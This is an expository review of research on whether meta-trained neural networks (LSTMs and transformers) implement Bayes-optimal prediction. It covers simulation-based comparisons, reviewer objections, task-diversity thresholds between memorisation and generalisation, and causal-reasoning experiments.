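In ten of the tasks, the network had to predict each observation before seeing it. At the start of each 20-step episode, the computer drew a hidden parameter, such as the bias of a coin, from a fixed prior. Three tasks used coins, each with a different prior over the bias. Three used draws with three possible outcomes, and four used continuous quantities. For all ten, an exact Bayesian predictor needs to keep only a few numbers, such as the counts of heads and tails, and update them by simple arithmetic.

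The other four tasks were two-armed bandits. The best policy for these came from the Gittins index, which scores each arm using only that arm's own record. The score exceeds the arm's expected payout by an amount that reflects what further pulls might reveal, so an arm with one win in two pulls scores higher than an arm with ten wins in twenty. The player always pulls the arm with the higher score.

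The networks were LSTMs, recurrent networks whose memory cells learn when to store information and when to erase it. Each layer had 32 units for the prediction tasks and 256 for the bandit tasks. Training ran for 10 million steps on the prediction tasks, using log-loss, and for 100 million steps on the bandit tasks, where the network learned only from rewards.

### Behaviour during and after training

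For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues gave the network and the exact predictor the same observations. They computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts at each step, summed the 20 values, and averaged the totals over 500 episodes. This measure is sensitive, though small errors add little to it. For a coin whose bias is drawn from the uniform prior, the best forecast after three heads in four tosses is a 0.667 probability of heads, and a network that forecast 0.65 would add just under a thousandth of a bit to the total.

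Bandit tasks required a different measure because several policies can be equally good. For example, when two arms have the same prior, the player can try either one first. The researchers therefore compared total rewards. On both kinds of task, they found the trained networks "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal agents.

A control added at a reviewer's suggestion used networks that had no memory and saw only a fixed window of recent observations. Short windows hurt performance badly. With a window as long as the episode, the networks nearly matched the LSTM on some tasks, including the three-outcome draws, but levelled off below it on others. So not every trained network would have matched the optimum on these tasks.

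In the second test, the researchers tracked ten networks per task during training, each with different random starting weights. At regular intervals, they measured how differently each pair of networks behaved and how far each network's behavior was from the optimal agent's. The networks behaved differently early on, then approached the optimal agent's behavior in similar ways. They learned the optimal behavior for different steps of the episode at different times. Ten runs with the same end point are better evidence than one good network, because a single success could be luck.

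### Comparing memories by simulation

The third test asks whether two agents compute their answers in the same way. Mikulik and colleagues treat each agent as a state machine, with a memory state, a rule for updating it and a rule for producing outputs. Machine M *simulates* machine N if there is a function φ from N's states to M's states that meets two conditions:

- **Transitions:** if an input takes N from state s to state s′, the same input takes M from φ(s) to φ(s′).
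- **Outputs:** for any input, N in state s and M in state φ(s) produce the same output.

Suppose one machine stores the full list of coin tosses and another stores only the counts. Let φ turn each list into its counts. If both machines then receive another head, the list grows by one entry, the head count rises by one, and φ still maps the list to the counts. Both machines also make the same forecast, so the counting machine simulates the list machine. The list machine does not simulate the counting machine, because that would require a function from counts to lists. Two heads and one tail could have come from three different lists, and a function can return only one of them.

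Real networks have continuous memory states, so the researchers tested for approximate simulation. They first compressed the LSTM's 64 or 512 memory values to the two to four dimensions with the most variation, matching the number of quantities that the exact solution tracks. They then trained a second, smaller network on 500 episodes to serve as φ and tested it on 500 others. They scored it on the error in the mapped states and on how much the outputs changed when they replaced an agent's state with its mapped counterpart in the other agent.

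The optimal agent simulated the trained networks well, with small errors in both states and outputs. When the networks simulated the optimal agent, the output errors were often substantial. Mikulik and colleagues think the networks retained more information than they needed. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they put the optimal agent in the same state, but they may put an LSTM in two different states. If they do, no function can map the optimal agent's single state to both. The theory allows this, and nothing in the penalty forces the network to merge the two states.

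This explanation is plausible, but the method may have added to the error. When the researchers placed a mapped state into an LSTM, they set only the leading two to four dimensions and fixed the others at their average values. The leading dimensions accounted for 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks' memories, so the LSTM ran on a state that lacked the remaining 3% to 12%.

The success in one direction also adds little to the behavioural result. Any machine that predicts perfectly must keep enough information to recover the counts, so the counting machine can simulate all of them, including one that stores the whole list. Success in the reverse direction would have shown that the network keeps no more information than the exact solution does, but the evidence for that is weak.

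A control with untrained networks supports this caution, since their state errors were often about as low as those of trained networks. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights gives almost every history a distinct internal state. A flexible φ can then read the counts from that state, although the network has learned nothing. The untrained networks did fail on outputs, so both scores are needed to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

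Later work found that order can affect forecasts as well as memory. Awada (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reports that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, often change their predictions when the same examples arrive in a different order. An exact Bayesian would not do this if the order carried no information. Awada traces the effect to the part of the network that encodes position and shows how to express the resulting increase in log-loss. Averaging the forecasts over different orders removes part of this increase. Measured by log-loss, a transformer can depend on order and still predict almost as well as the Bayesian.

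### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS accepted *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) and published the reviews, which were favourable overall. One reviewer thought the paper's main value was to show researchers that what they call "learning how to learn" is probably just learning a better prior. But the reviewers also raised objections that apply to much of the later work.

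Two reviewers found the main result unsurprising. One wrote that the method would of course work if the network can represent the best policy and training rewards that policy. The other asked what alternative the experiments could have ruled out. The researchers replied that theory predicts how a fully trained network behaves, but not how it organises its memory. Both objections are fair, but it was still worth checking that a standard training method finds the optimum, even on easy problems.

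One reviewer called the amount of training "eye-watering". A bandit with two win-or-lose arms and 20 pulls has 8,855 possible records of wins and losses on which a decision could depend, so 100 million training steps is more than 11,000 for each record. The researchers answered that the networks had converged after between a tenth and a thousandth of the training, but they agreed that this was still inefficient and had not tried to reduce it. The inefficiency matters to the case for learned priors because an expert who can write down the prior for such a bandit needs no training data.

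A reviewer was also concerned that the networks were not tested outside the training distribution, and suspected that the mismatch in memory reflected accidental patterns in the training data, which would cause errors on new tasks. In the paper, networks trained on 20-step episodes still do well at 30 steps. In their reply, the researchers reported that the networks also coped surprisingly well with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, for reasons they could not explain. Longer episodes test whether the updating rule keeps working, but the hidden parameters still came from the training prior, so the results did not settle whether the networks would make errors on new tasks.

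A third reviewer doubted the simulation results because the network that served as φ might itself perform some of the computation. The researchers replied that no φ, however flexible, can map one state to two different states. This answers the objection to the negative result, in which the LSTM failed to simulate the optimal agent, but not to the positive one, because the untrained controls show how much a flexible φ can extract from a random memory.

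Finally, a reviewer objected to the paper's claims about harder problems, pointing out that success on a two-armed bandit is weak evidence of success at games such as chess and Go, where the right move is hard to find even when the player can see the whole position. The researchers softened the wording of the full paper, which now says that meta-learning "might serve as" a general technique for approximating Bayes-optimal agents, including where no tractable model exists. The abstract in the proceedings, by Mikulik and colleagues, still says that it "is a general technique" for this.

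### Training the memory to predict

If networks keep surplus information because nothing discourages it, a different training objective might help. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) trained the memory to predict the next observation and reward instead of training it on reward alone. The predictions had to pass through a narrow layer that was penalized for carrying unnecessary information. A separate small network chose actions from that layer's contents. Kuo and colleagues used the simulation test to compare this design with a standard reward-trained network with layers of the same size.

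On an ordinary two-armed bandit, both designs earned near-optimal reward. When the researchers mapped the Bayesian states onto the narrow layer, the error was 0.054 for the standard network and 0.008 for the predictive one. The large recurrent layer behind it was still far from compact in both designs, so the improvement was limited to the narrow layer that feeds the policy.

The two designs also earned different rewards on a harder bandit, a version of the eleven-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues in which a payout of 0.3 from the informative arm meant that arm 3 was the good one. The standard network learned to pull the informative arm first but did not use the information consistently, while the predictive network learned the optimal policy. Standard training's failure to learn such a simple policy shows how much the theorem's assumption about convergence can matter.

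Kuo and colleagues also tested transfer, as the 2020 reviewer had wanted. In their version of a classic problem, a player must choose between two doors, one hiding treasure and the other a tiger that may switch sides. The player can give up some reward to listen first, but what they hear may be wrong. The researchers trained networks with listening that was 70% accurate and tested them at 80%. The predictive network had an average return of −15.9, against −25.6 for the standard one. This fits the reviewer's suspicion that poorly organised memory harms generalisation. But the standard network had already fallen short of the optimum at 70%, so its memory may not be the only reason it did worse at 80%.

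### Sources that change without warning

The 2020 tasks kept the hidden parameter fixed within an episode and cleared the memory between episodes. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) dropped both conditions. It used sequences of 256 tosses in which the coin could change at any point without a signal.

When a coin's bias can change, an optimal predictor must weigh old evidence against the chance that it is out of date. Suppose that 100 tosses with 90 heads are followed by ten tails. A standard rule for a coin with a fixed bias gives the probability of heads as (heads + ½)/(tosses + 1), which is 0.82 for all 110 tosses. Someone who knew that the coin had changed after toss 100 would apply the rule to only the last ten tosses and forecast 0.05. The Bayesian forecast averages over every possible set of change points, weighted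 by how well each explains the data.

Exact algorithms for this average exist only for certain priors. One of them, Partition Tree Weighting, assumes that the coin changes at the midpoint of the sequence with probability one half. If the coin does change there, the same assumption applies to each half, and so on. This allows about 2 × 10⁴⁵ ways to divide 256 tosses, but the repeated halving lets the algorithm average over all of them with little computation. A second algorithm, LIN, covers every possible division, with different prior weights.

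Genewein and colleagues trained several kinds of network on sequences from each prior, with ten random starts per network. They measured regret, the excess log-loss relative to a predictor that always knows the current coin's bias. On data from the LIN prior, every network in every run came very close to the exact algorithm. On the halving prior, the best run of every type except the simplest recurrent network was near-optimal, though some types trained less reliably than others. When the coin changed at fixed intervals, the networks learned when the changes happened and did as well as a predictor that was told about each one.

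The researchers then changed the distribution of segment lengths at test time. Networks trained on LIN data performed almost exactly like the LIN algorithm on the new data, so they had learned its assumptions too. Networks trained on the halving prior did slightly better than the exact algorithm for that prior, but those that had matched it most closely in training had the smallest advantage. A network that closely imitates a Bayesian predictor therefore also reproduces its errors when the prior is wrong. All the networks got worse on sequences longer than 256 tosses, though the LSTMs degraded least.

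### Larger hypothesis spaces and other architectures

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) addresses the objection that networks succeed by memorising typical cases. It uses tasks with far too many hypotheses to memorise. In one task, each sequence comes from a hidden one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such pairings, and training used 100,000 of them. After the network has seen some pairs, the best forecast for a new input gives equal probability to every output not yet used. With five outputs left, the uncertainty should be log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

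A transformer with 2.7 million weights matched the correct uncertainty to within about a thousandth of a bit, but on new inputs it put an average of 2.7% of the probability in the wrong places. In a similar check on regression problems, Wakayama and Suzuki found that the coefficients implied by a transformer's predictions followed the optimal Bayesian mixture.

Performance depended heavily on architecture in the tests by Agarwal and colleagues. One task showed 16 pairs of symbols and then asked for the partner of a given symbol. The transformer answered correctly every time, a newer recurrent design called Mamba was right 97.8% of the time, and an LSTM was right 0.5% of the time, no better than chance. The LSTM also failed to track a hidden state that changed over time when each sequence began with a new set of rules, which the network had to read and then apply. LSTMs did well on changing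 coins, where the rules of change were the same in every sequence.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) extended the method to choosing between families of hypotheses. In one family, symbols swap in pairs, so if 3 becomes 7, then 7 must become 3. In another, they rotate in groups of three. A small transformer trained on such sequences estimated the probability of each family with an average error below 0.001. Leading language models shifted their forecasts in the right direction on the same tasks, but their calibration was about 55 times worse. Dalal and colleagues consider that figure rough because they could see only part of the language models' probabilities. The comparison is also uneven because the small transformer had trained on exactly these tasks.

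### Random programs as a very broad prior

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a narrow family of tasks. The broadest family anyone has proposed is the set of all computer programs. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that treats every program as a hypothesis and gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for a ten-bit program and one in a million for a twenty-bit program. This predictor eventually does well on any sequence a computer could generate, but nobody can run it, because some programs never stop and there is no general way to tell which.

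In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used meta-learning to approximate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for at most 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs. They first checked their networks on a simpler source with a known optimum, in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. The largest transformer matched the exact predictor there, and the largest LSTM came close.

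For the random programs, the experiments had only an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss. This was the log(1/w) bound for Bayesian mixtures, where w is the prior weight of the program that generated the sequence. All the networks beat this bound. But many programs can produce the same output, which makes the ideal predictor's true loss lower than the bound by an unknown amount, so the result doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal.

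Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on other tasks, such as reversing a string, but they did poorly on sequences longer than those in training. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, found that models first trained on the output of random computations learned faster and generalised better when trained further on real data.

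A prior over all programs comes close to removing the expert's choice of hypotheses, but it spreads training very thinly across them. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) drew 164 million programs from a fixed prior of this kind. They looked for five simple types of number sequence and found only arithmetic sequences, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. As an alternative, they trained a second network to write programs and rewarded it for those that continued the first network's recent progress. The second network soon produced Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences.

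The first network then predicted text, images, music and speech better than one trained on the fixed prior, although neither had trained on any such data. It also learned several new tasks from examples in its input, while the other network showed little sign of learning them. A hand-designed source of nested, grammar-like sequences still worked better for text and code. Cowsik and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 25 million weights, and they used natural text and DNA to tune the training settings. Their system found useful hypotheses that nobody had listed, but the researchers still decided what counted as useful, and they chose the reward after trying several.

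### Problems without a known optimum

An exact comparison requires a known optimal solution. Genewein and colleagues name this requirement as the main obstacle to using real-world data. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of the 2020 paper wrote that analytically solvable tasks "seem fundamentally different from problems of real significance".

A learned prior can be tested exactly only on tasks where an expert can write down the prior and carry out the inference, and nobody needs to replace the expert on those tasks. The experiments show that training can recover a prior the researchers already had, which supports the weaker reading of the claim that learned priors can replace hand-designed hypotheses. The stronger reading concerns tasks whose prior nobody can write down, and applying the results to those tasks is extrapolation.

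Using a universal prior does not restore the guarantee. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an argument by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can keep any of the ideal predictor's optimality properties. A network trained on random programs may still be useful, but its merits have to be tested, like those of any other predictor.

Even on solvable tasks, average scores can hide rare failures. Tests with 500 or 10,000 episodes would almost certainly miss the kind of fault that Li and Teng constructed, which affects one training sequence in a million. Comparing scores with a known optimum is better at exposing failures on common cases. It lets researchers tell a badly trained network from a hard problem. Without that comparison, the poor play on the eleven-armed bandit might have been mistaken for the best possible.

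## Experiments on which prior a network has learned

In most of the tests against exact solutions, researchers drew a new hidden parameter for every training sequence, so the network trained on the whole family of tasks, and matching the family's prior was the same as matching the training data. Real training sets cover fewer tasks. Someone who trains a network on measurements from 500 insect species hopes that it will work on the 501st, but by the theorem, the predictor with the lowest training loss has a prior that covers only those 500.

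### Two candidate priors

Several groups have studied this problem with the same design. They draw M tasks at random from a broad family, train a transformer on fresh data from those tasks only, and compare its forecasts with those of two exact Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a uniform prior over the M training tasks, while the generalising predictor has a prior over the whole family. For any M, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible average loss on the training tasks, and the generalising predictor has the lowest on new tasks from the family.

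The earlier coin example shows how much can depend on this. If a researcher drew only two coins from the uniform family and happened to get biases of 0.1 and 0.9, the memorising predictor would forecast 0.89 and the generalising predictor 0.67. With a thousand coins, the two forecasts would almost agree, because the coins' biases would cover the range from 0 to 1 densely. So as M grows, a network gains less from memorising.

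In the pairing task of Agarwal and colleagues, the transformer behaved as if any pairing were possible, not only the 100,000 in its training set. This was an early hint that a network's prior can extend beyond its training tasks. There are 116,280 ways to assign outputs to four inputs, so a predictor that expected only the training pairings could usually work out the rest after four or five pairs.

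### The task-diversity threshold in linear regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied M systematically in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a list of eight coefficients, w, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The network saw up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and an output equal to the sum of the inputs weighted by the coefficients, plus noise. It had to predict each output from that example's inputs and the earlier examples.

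Both Bayesian predictors have exact formulas here. The memorising predictor estimates the coefficients as a weighted average of the M training tasks:

ŵ = Σᵢ πᵢwᵢ, with πᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

Eᵢ is the total squared error that task i's coefficients would make on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalising predictor uses ridge regression, which fits the examples while pulling the coefficients towards zero:

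ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the inputs, y holds the outputs and I is the identity matrix. None of the training tasks appear in this formula.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor. It did as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. It did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks, but its loss on the training tasks rose above the minimum.

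Raventós and colleagues then gave the network more data from the same tasks. When M was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data made the network memorise more, as one would expect. Above the threshold, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the network saw each task many times. With 32,768 tasks, the standard run of 128 million sequences included about 3,900 from each.

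Raventós and colleagues checked whether the network had trained too briefly to memorise so many tasks. They quadrupled the training time of a smaller transformer, and its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. They also checked whether the network had memorised the tasks imprecisely, which would blur its prior and help with new tasks by accident. For this test, they replaced each training task in the memorising prior with a small bell curve and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor.

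When the coefficients were drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, networks above the threshold learned the best predictor for that distribution instead of defaulting to ridge regression. They had learned the shape of the distribution from a finite sample.

The threshold also grew slowly with the size of the problem, from roughly 16,000 tasks for eight coefficients to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. But the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so a learner that had to cover it with memorised examples would soon need far more tasks than anyone could supply.

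### Generalisation that fades with more training

A network's final state may not show how its behaviour changed during training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked two-layer transformers throughout training on the same kind of regression problem in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network came to match the memorising predictor. Earlier studies had found this pattern, usually called transient generalisation, in regression and classification. With 362 or more tasks, the networks came to match ridge regression and continued to do so for the rest of training.

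Carroll and colleagues' networks therefore stopped memorising at a few hundred tasks, while the threshold for Raventós and colleagues' larger network was above 16,000. Both groups used eight coefficients and 16 examples. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the groups located their thresholds in different ways and used different amounts of noise. But a gap this large suggests that the threshold depends heavily on the network and its training as well as on the tasks.

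To explain why a network would learn the less accurate solution first, Carroll and colleagues borrow a result about Bayesian inference over a network's weights. After n observations, the probability of a solution depends mainly on the quantity

nℓ + λ log n

Here ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ is its complexity, roughly the number of parameters it effectively uses. A lower total means a higher probability. Since n grows faster than log n, complexity matters most when n is small and loss matters most when n is large.

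Suppose the memorising solution has a loss 0.01 lower than the generalising one, and a complexity 10 higher. The generalising solution is then more probable up to about 9,100 observations, and the memorising one after that. If adding tasks cuts the difference in loss to 0.001, the switch comes at about 117,000 observations, even if the complexity stays the same. Memorising more tasks should also increase the memorising solution's complexity, which would delay the switch further.

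Carroll and colleagues estimated the complexity of their trained networks by measuring how much the loss rose when they changed the weights slightly. As expected, the complexity of the memorising networks increased with M, and it passed that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where transient generalisation began. Above 32 tasks it unexpectedly stopped rising, possibly because those networks had not fully memorised their tasks.

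The analogy is imperfect because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference over weights. It also predicts that the memorising predictor should always replace ridge regression eventually, since it has a lower loss for any finite M. Carroll and colleagues saw no such change above their threshold, and they left open whether the networks lacked the capacity to memorise, needed more training or had lost the ability to change.

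### A formula for the trade-off

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the idea of a trade-off between loss and complexity into a formula that predicts a network's outputs. They tested it on three kinds of task:

- **Balls and urns:** each task is an urn with its own proportions of several types of ball, and the network predicts the next ball drawn. The generalising predictor counts the balls so far and adds one to each count.
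- **Linear regression:** this follows the design of Raventós and colleagues.
- **Classification:** the network sees noisy items with labels, then a noisy copy of one of them without its label. The memorising predictor relies on labels from training, while the generalising predictor copies the label of the most similar items in the sequence.

The formula treats the network's forecast as a weighted average of the two predictors' forecasts. The weight on the memorising predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

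η = γN^(1−α)(L_gen − L_mem) − ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

N is the number of training steps, L is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks and K is the predictor's complexity. To estimate K, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a short program, compressed it together with any data it needed, and took the smallest file size from four compression methods. The memorising program stores every training task, so its file grows with M, while the generalising program stays the same size.

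The researchers fitted only three parameters: α accounts for the diminishing returns of further training, β sets how strongly complexity counts, and γ scales the effect of the loss. Early in training, when N is small, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. Further training increases the loss term until η passes zero and the network switches to memorising. Adding tasks shrinks the difference in loss and widens the difference in complexity, so this switch happens later.

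The formula closely matched the networks across 72 combinations of task type, network width and other settings, each with 11 training runs. On average, it explained 97% of the variation in the networks' regression outputs. Mean agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for balls and urns. The researchers fitted its parameters on 80% of the combinations of training time and task number, and the formula also worked on the remaining 20%.

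This is strong evidence for the general form of the trade-off, with some reservations. In three of the classification settings, the size of the compressed file underestimated the complexity of the generalising program, and the researchers multiplied it by five to get a good fit. The fit also covers only sequences from the training tasks. The formula does not apply at the very start of training, when the network resembles neither predictor.

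Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the idea that networks above the threshold only move towards the generalising predictor. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks came closer to both predictors during training, but approached the memorising one faster. They expect such networks to memorise if trained long enough. However, they used at most 4,096 tasks and smaller networks than Raventós and colleagues, so their results don't settle what would happen to the network that Raventós and colleagues trained on 32,768 tasks.

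A later study by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, suggests that both groups could be right, for different numbers of tasks. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol's probabilities depend only on the symbol before it. By removing connections inside the networks one at a time, they identified separate circuits for memorising and generalising. They also found two thresholds in the number of tasks. The lower one depends on which circuit forms faster during training. Below it the network goes straight to memorising, and above it the generalising circuit forms first.

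The higher threshold appears to come from limited capacity. Between the two thresholds, generalisation is temporary, and its duration scales roughly as the inverse square of the distance to the higher threshold, so halving that distance makes it last about four times as long. Beyond the higher threshold, the network could not reliably store and retrieve any of its training chains, and Gibson and colleagues infer that it would generalise indefinitely. This would answer the question that Carroll and colleagues left open, at least for Markov chains.

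Recent mathematical models reproduce some of these findings. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) models documents drawn from a mixture of topics. When the topics are diverse enough, the general solution appears first and is later replaced by the specialised one. The more diverse the topics, the longer the general solution lasts. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also derives separate memorising and generalising phases as the number of tasks increases.

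### Reading a prior from a network's own continuations

All of these comparisons test a network's forecasts against candidates that the researchers already had in mind. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, used a method called predictive Monte Carlo to estimate the network's prior directly. They first applied it to a transformer that had trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, writing heads as one and tails as zero:

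1. Start with an empty prompt and get the network's forecast for the first toss.
2. Draw a one or a zero at random, using the forecast probability.
3. Add the result to the sequence, get the next forecast and draw again, up to 450 tosses.
4. Record the proportion of ones in the finished sequence, which serves as the coin's bias.
5. Repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times. The spread of the 1,000 proportions is an estimate of the network's implicit prior.

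The method works because each draw affects the forecasts that follow. Under a uniform prior, the forecast probability of a one starts at one half. If the first draw is a one, Laplace's rule raises the next forecast to two thirds. Early draws therefore influence the long-run proportion of ones in each sequence, and over many sequences these proportions spread evenly between zero and one. The 1,000 proportions from the trained network closely followed this uniform distribution.

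To estimate the posterior, Aswadi and colleagues started from a prompt of 32 tosses, with 5 ones and 27 zeros, instead of an empty prompt. The uniform prior is Beta(1,1), and Bayes' rule adds the number of ones to the first parameter and the number of zeros to the second. The exact posterior is therefore Beta(6,28), which has a single peak, a mean of about 0.18 and a standard deviation of about 0.06. The proportions of ones in the completed sequences, prompt included, closely matched this distribution too.

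A single forecast could not have shown this, because networks with different priors can make the same first forecast. A network whose prior contains only fair coins would also forecast one half for the first toss, but it would never change its forecast, so about 95% of its sequences would end with a proportion of heads within 0.05 of one half.

Aswadi and colleagues give an example from regression, where researchers often compare only average predictions. Suppose a single example shows that two unknown coefficients add up to about 1. Under a bell-curve prior, both are probably near one half. Under a prior in which coefficients are often zero, it is more likely that one is near 1 and the other near 0, but the example doesn't show which. Both priors give an average estimate of one half for each coefficient. They also give an average of zero for the first coefficient minus the second, but most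 of the probability for that difference is near zero under the bell-curve prior and near 1 and −1 under the other.

Predictive Monte Carlo still uses only the network's forecasts. Its advantage is that it follows them through long sequences, where differences between priors show up, and expresses the result as a distribution over tasks. This takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 sequences of 450 tosses require 450,000 forecasts for each prompt.

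The researchers then applied the method to regression, balls and urns, and Markov chains. With four or eight training tasks, the estimated priors clustered around those tasks, as expected from memorising. As the number of tasks increased, the posteriors moved towards the generalising predictor's. Transient generalisation also appeared, at 32 tasks for regression and urns and at eight for Markov chains. For urns, the shift from memorising to generalising showed up in the estimated posteriors after 16 draws but not in a direct comparison of forecasts on the same prompts. So the earlier findings did not come only from how researchers had compared forecasts, though Aswadi and colleagues trained each network only once.

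The result was harder to interpret when the regression network with eight training tasks received examples from a new task, because the estimated posterior matched neither the memorising nor the generalising one. The network may have learned a third prior, or the method may have failed. For coins, urns and regression, predictive Monte Carlo assumes that the order of observations carries no information, at least in the long run, and a trained network may violate this. This is a serious concern because Awada found that transformers often change their predictions when examples are reordered. Aswadi and colleagues did not verify the assumption, because no practical test of it exists. The method is therefore least trustworthy on unfamiliar tasks, where it would be most useful, and most trustworthy where its output agrees with a known answer.

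### A bias that nobody chose

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because the network does not follow the prior that its training tasks define. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the behaviour is approximately Bayesian if the prior also includes a preference for simple predictors. The disagreement is partly about terminology. On both accounts, a trained network's prior comes partly from the task distribution and partly from the architecture and training procedure.

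This changes the argument for replacing hand-written priors. In the idealised theorem, whoever chooses the tasks also chooses the prior, but in these experiments networks trained on the same tasks could end up with different priors. Raventós and colleagues lowered the threshold by increasing weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks a network's weights during training, but this also made the network less accurate. Making their small transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold, and Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorised more. A developer who moves to a bigger network may therefore need more varied tasks to get the same generalisation.

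The effect of task diversity also depends on the type of learner. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner whose internal features stay fixed with one that adapts its features during training. More diverse training tasks helped both learners on unseen tasks, but they lowered the fixed-feature learner's accuracy on its training tasks. The other learner mostly improved without that loss.

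This added bias is often useful to someone who wants to learn a prior from the world. The strong reading of the replacement claim requires a supply of tasks that nobody designed, and any real supply is finite. If a network can infer a whole family of tasks from several thousand of its members, the supply doesn't have to include every task the network will be given. But when the training tasks are the only ones that matter, the same bias makes the network predict them less accurately than it could.

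The experiments also provide little evidence about tasks outside the family, because in nearly all of them the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, which the researchers had chosen. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) goes further, showing that when tasks lie in low-dimensional subspaces, enough diversity can let a network generalise to regions where the training distribution has zero probability density. That result depends on the tasks having this structure, which a developer with real data would have to establish first.

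A developer also cannot tell from the training loss when the prior changes. During transient generalisation, the loss on training tasks keeps falling while the error on new tasks rises. A developer using the imagined database of insect measurements would have to hold back entire species to notice this. Holding back a few specimens of each species would not help, because a network that had memorised the species would predict those specimens very well.

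## Experiments on causal reasoning in meta-trained agents

A network that predicts coin tosses only has to forecast data like the data it has already seen. Answering a causal question means predicting what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, and a learner that knows every correlation exactly can still get this wrong. Dasgupta and colleagues reported that agents they trained without a causal graph or do-calculus still learned to reason about causes.

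### The task and the agents

Each episode used a causal graph with five nodes, X1 to X5. Arrows ran only from lower-numbered to higher-numbered nodes, which ruled out loops and left ten possible arrows. Each possible arrow had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, with 0 meaning no arrow, so there were 3¹⁰ = 59,049 graphs. Each node's value was the weighted sum of the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent never saw X1, which could therefore act as a hidden confounder.

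Each episode had five steps. In each of the first four, which made up the information phase, the agent picked one of the four visible nodes and then saw the values of all four. In the version with interventions, picking a node set it to 5, far outside its usual range. In the last step, the quiz, the environment set a random visible node to −5 and showed the agent which one. The agent then picked a node and received that node's value as the reward.

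An agent that picks a node at random earns −1.25 on average, because one of the four nodes is always at −5 and the others average zero. An agent that only avoids the node at −5 earns about 0. To earn more, it has to predict how the other nodes respond.

The agent was an LSTM with 192 units, trained with model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase reward without giving the agent a model of its environment. Rewards came after only four steps of gathering data, so the agents did not face the exploration problems that sparse rewards cause. Dasgupta and colleagues trained eight copies of each agent, froze the weights and tested them on 408 held-out graphs, which were 12 randomly chosen graphs and every relabelled version of them. Each graph had four possible quizzes, for a total of 1,632 test episodes. Two simple learners without memory did as badly as expected, earning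 average rewards of −1.25 and 0.08.

### Where correlation picks the wrong node

Suppose that one episode has the following graph, with noise added to every node:

X2 = X1, X3 = X1 − X2, X4 = −X1, X5 = X4 − X1

If someone merely observes X2 at −5, that is evidence about the hidden X1. X2 is the sum of X1 and its own noise, which vary equally, so the best guess divides the −5 evenly between them and puts X1 near −2.5. But if the environment sets X2 to −5, the value reveals nothing about X1, which stays near 0. The expected values of the other visible nodes differ accordingly:

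| Node | X2 observed at −5 | X2 set to −5 |
|---|---|---|
| X3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| X4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| X5 | 5 | 0 |

In the quiz, a learner that relies on correlations picks X5 and earns about 0, while one that accounts for the intervention picks X3 and earns about 5.

### Learning from observation

In the first experiment, the agents could not intervene during the information phase. Some received ordinary samples from the graph, regardless of which node they picked. Others received "conditional" samples, in which the node they picked happened to be at 5 and the other nodes took values consistent with that. In *Meta-reinforcement learning of causal strategies*, a shorter workshop paper from later in 2019 on the same experiments, Dasgupta, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues explain the difference with smoking and cancer. Ordinary samples are like randomly chosen people, and conditional samples are like people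 chosen because they smoke heavily or not at all. An intervention is like a randomised trial that assigns people to smoke.
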